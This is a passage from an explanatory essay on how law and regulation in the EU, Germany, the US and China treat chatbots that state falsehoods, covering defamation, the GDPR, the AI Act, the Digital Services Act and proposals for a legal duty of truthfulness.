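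The airline is responsible to the customer either way. The business that uses a chatbot bears the cost of its mistakes, whether or not that business built the model. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy.

### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their providers must declare that level in the instructions for use. The Act does not set a maximum error rate. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

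Under the EU's AI Act, a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it important questions. But since August 2025, providers of the general-purpose models behind such chatbots have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data, and tell companies that build on the models about their capabilities and limitations. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to, for example, public health, safety or society as a whole. A provider can meet all these duties with a model that often gives false answers, if it documents the limitation and the errors do not amount to a systemic risk.

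The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed and Meta refused, though Meta remains bound by the Act. The code names four systemic risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions hallucination only as a tendency of models to consider when looking for the sources of systemic risks.

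The Digital Services Act, an EU law about online platforms, may matter more. The Irish Times reported on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT faces additional obligations under the law (*ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*). Very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on public debate and elections, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. These duties could cover a pattern of wrong answers about voting, but not every wrong answer would be a violation.

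The United States has no comparable federal law. NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI lists confabulation among twelve risks. It suggests that organizations check the sources and citations in a system's outputs before and after release, and avoid judging a system by narrow or anecdotal tests. Both suggestions address errors that have appeared in court filings and benchmark reports. The profile is voluntary unless a contract or law requires an organization to follow it.

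### A false accusation and a false statistic

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, a private person with no criminal record, and the chatbot answers that he murdered two children. Suppose also that a chatbot tells thousands of users that a health reform cut hospital waiting times by 12%, when the true figure is 2%, and that no user loses money as a result.

| Route | Binding? | Murder accusation | Waiting-time figure |
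|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR accuracy principle | Yes | Applies | Does not apply, because it is not personal data |
| US defamation law | Yes | Applies if the applicant can prove negligence | Nobody has a damaged reputation |
| German law, as the Munich court reads it | Yes | Applies, and the company may have to prove the claim true | Nobody has a damaged reputation |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Yes | Protects an employer who relied on the answer and lost money, not the applicant | Nobody has lost money |
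| AI Act, Article 15 | For high-risk systems | Applies if the provider sells the system for hiring | Does not normally apply |
| Digital Services Act | For very large services | Possible only as part of a wider risk | Possible if such errors distort public debate |
| Code of practice | No | No remedy | No remedy |
| NIST profile | No | Counts as confabulation, but no remedy | Counts as confabulation, but no remedy |

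In theory, the applicant has several options. He would have a stronger case than Starbuck, because a private person does not have to prove actual malice, and a stronger case than Walters if the employer believed the answer and rejected him. The hardest part would be finding out what the chatbot said, because employers seldom tell applicants and the chatbot may give a different answer when the applicant asks.

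Holmen is the only person known to have read the false story before he reported it. A defamation claim would be weak without another reader. The GDPR does not require another reader, so it is better suited to errors that people discover by asking about themselves, although its enforcement has been weak so far.

The false statistic falls almost entirely outside these rules, partly by design. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court ruled out treating criticism of government as libel against the officials responsible for it, because a government that could sue its critics could silence them. People who argue about public policy will make mistakes, which a free society usually leaves others to correct. Mistakes in private chats are harder to correct this way because critics do not see them.

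### A legal duty of truthfulness

Wachter and colleagues want to close this gap. They searched EU law for existing duties to tell the truth and found few, mostly limited to particular sectors, professions or state bodies. They therefore propose a new duty for language model providers to reduce careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with reliable knowledge and draw on diverse and representative sources. The duty would apply to the waiting-time figure even though that figure has no individual victim.

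Wachter and colleagues' most promising legal precedent is a 2013 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible for defamatory search suggestions. The Munich court declined to apply that decision to AI Overviews because an overview gives its own answer, whereas a search suggestion only proposes a query. The court did not decide whether Google has to check overviews before anyone complains. In cases about reputation, German law may therefore already be moving beyond Wachter and colleagues' starting point, but it has not moved towards a general duty of truthfulness, since the Munich publishers could sue only because the false claims were about them.

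Wachter and colleagues also examined product liability. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it could help someone who is physically harmed by following false medical advice. It does not cover a damaged reputation or a misinformed public. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a separate AI liability proposal.

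A duty to reduce errors is more realistic than a ban on them. A model that answers freely will sometimes be wrong, and a strict ban would push providers towards systems that refuse most questions. Wachter and colleagues describe measures that a regulator could check, such as better selection of training data, expert feedback, independent audits and reliable tests, though these would not guarantee that any particular answer is true.

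### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues object to making accuracy the primary goal of regulation. They observe that European data protection authorities already treat it as the main remedy for hallucination. Sweden's authority, for example, recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. Li and colleagues warn of an "accuracy paradox", in which people trust a more accurate model more and check it less, so its remaining errors do more harm.

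The experiments on readers support part of this argument, since people who trusted chatbots more checked them less. But for the whole argument to hold, greater trust would have to do more harm than the fall in errors prevents. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73% of the time. At that rate, 100 wrong answers would produce 73 false beliefs. A model that made over 27% fewer errors would produce fewer false beliefs even if people accepted every error. The paradox is more plausible where people currently check most answers, as professionals may do, or where the remaining errors are especially harmful.

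Li and colleagues also worry that models could narrow the range of views people know about. A model may suggest a consensus where experts disagree, even if each sentence in its answer is accurate. For example, the 2% fall in waiting times might be based on waits measured from a patient's first hospital appointment, while critics measure from the day a doctor referred the patient. A chatbot that gives everyone the official figure would pass an accuracy test but omit the disagreement that voters need to know about. This part of the argument is conceptual, and measuring the effect would require comparing the range of views people know about before and after they use such a model.

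Li and colleagues' argument conflicts less with that of Wachter and colleagues than it first appears. Wachter and colleagues' proposal already asks for plural sources, and their concept of careless speech includes missing context and false confidence. Li and colleagues want regulators to combine greater accuracy with expressions of uncertainty, transparency and more control for users.

Under either proposal, a regulator that measured only the share of correct answers would reward guessing, as many benchmarks do. It should therefore count wrong answers separately from abstentions.

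### Who decides what is true

The most serious objection to a duty of truthfulness is that someone has to enforce it. A government that can punish false answers about its hospital reform can also decide that its own figures are true and penalize a chatbot for repeating its critics' figures. The law would then protect the kind of error that Popper thought open societies should be best at correcting.

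China and the United States have both combined demands for truth with political demands, which shows how easily a government can put its views on disputed subjects into a standard of truth. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to improve the accuracy of outputs and also to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. The administration's AI plan of the same month recommended removing references to misinformation from NIST's risk framework. The American order is much narrower than the Chinese rules, since it covers what agencies buy and does not restrict what companies offer the public.

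American constitutional law would also limit a general duty. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honors, and refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech. The Munich court gave Google's interest in expression little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it, but a US court might instead consider users' interest in receiving information.

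Wachter and colleagues argue that providers should align models with truth through open, democratic processes. This would make it harder for a ministry or a company to settle disputed questions alone, but a majority can still be wrong, and public consultation is too slow to settle every question people ask chatbots. To fit Popper's account, the process would have to leave every accepted answer open to challenge, including by people who were outvoted.

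Some duties require officials to make fewer judgments about what is true. A regulator could make providers publish error rates, give auditors access and respond when someone reports a mistake. It could also require answers to match the sources they cite. The Munich judges could see that an article did not mention the publishers without deciding whether their business was honest. The same check would catch a chatbot that cites official statistics for a 12% fall in waiting times when those statistics show 2%, and critics could still dispute the 2%. But if the official statistics were wrong, a chatbot that repeated them accurately would pass.
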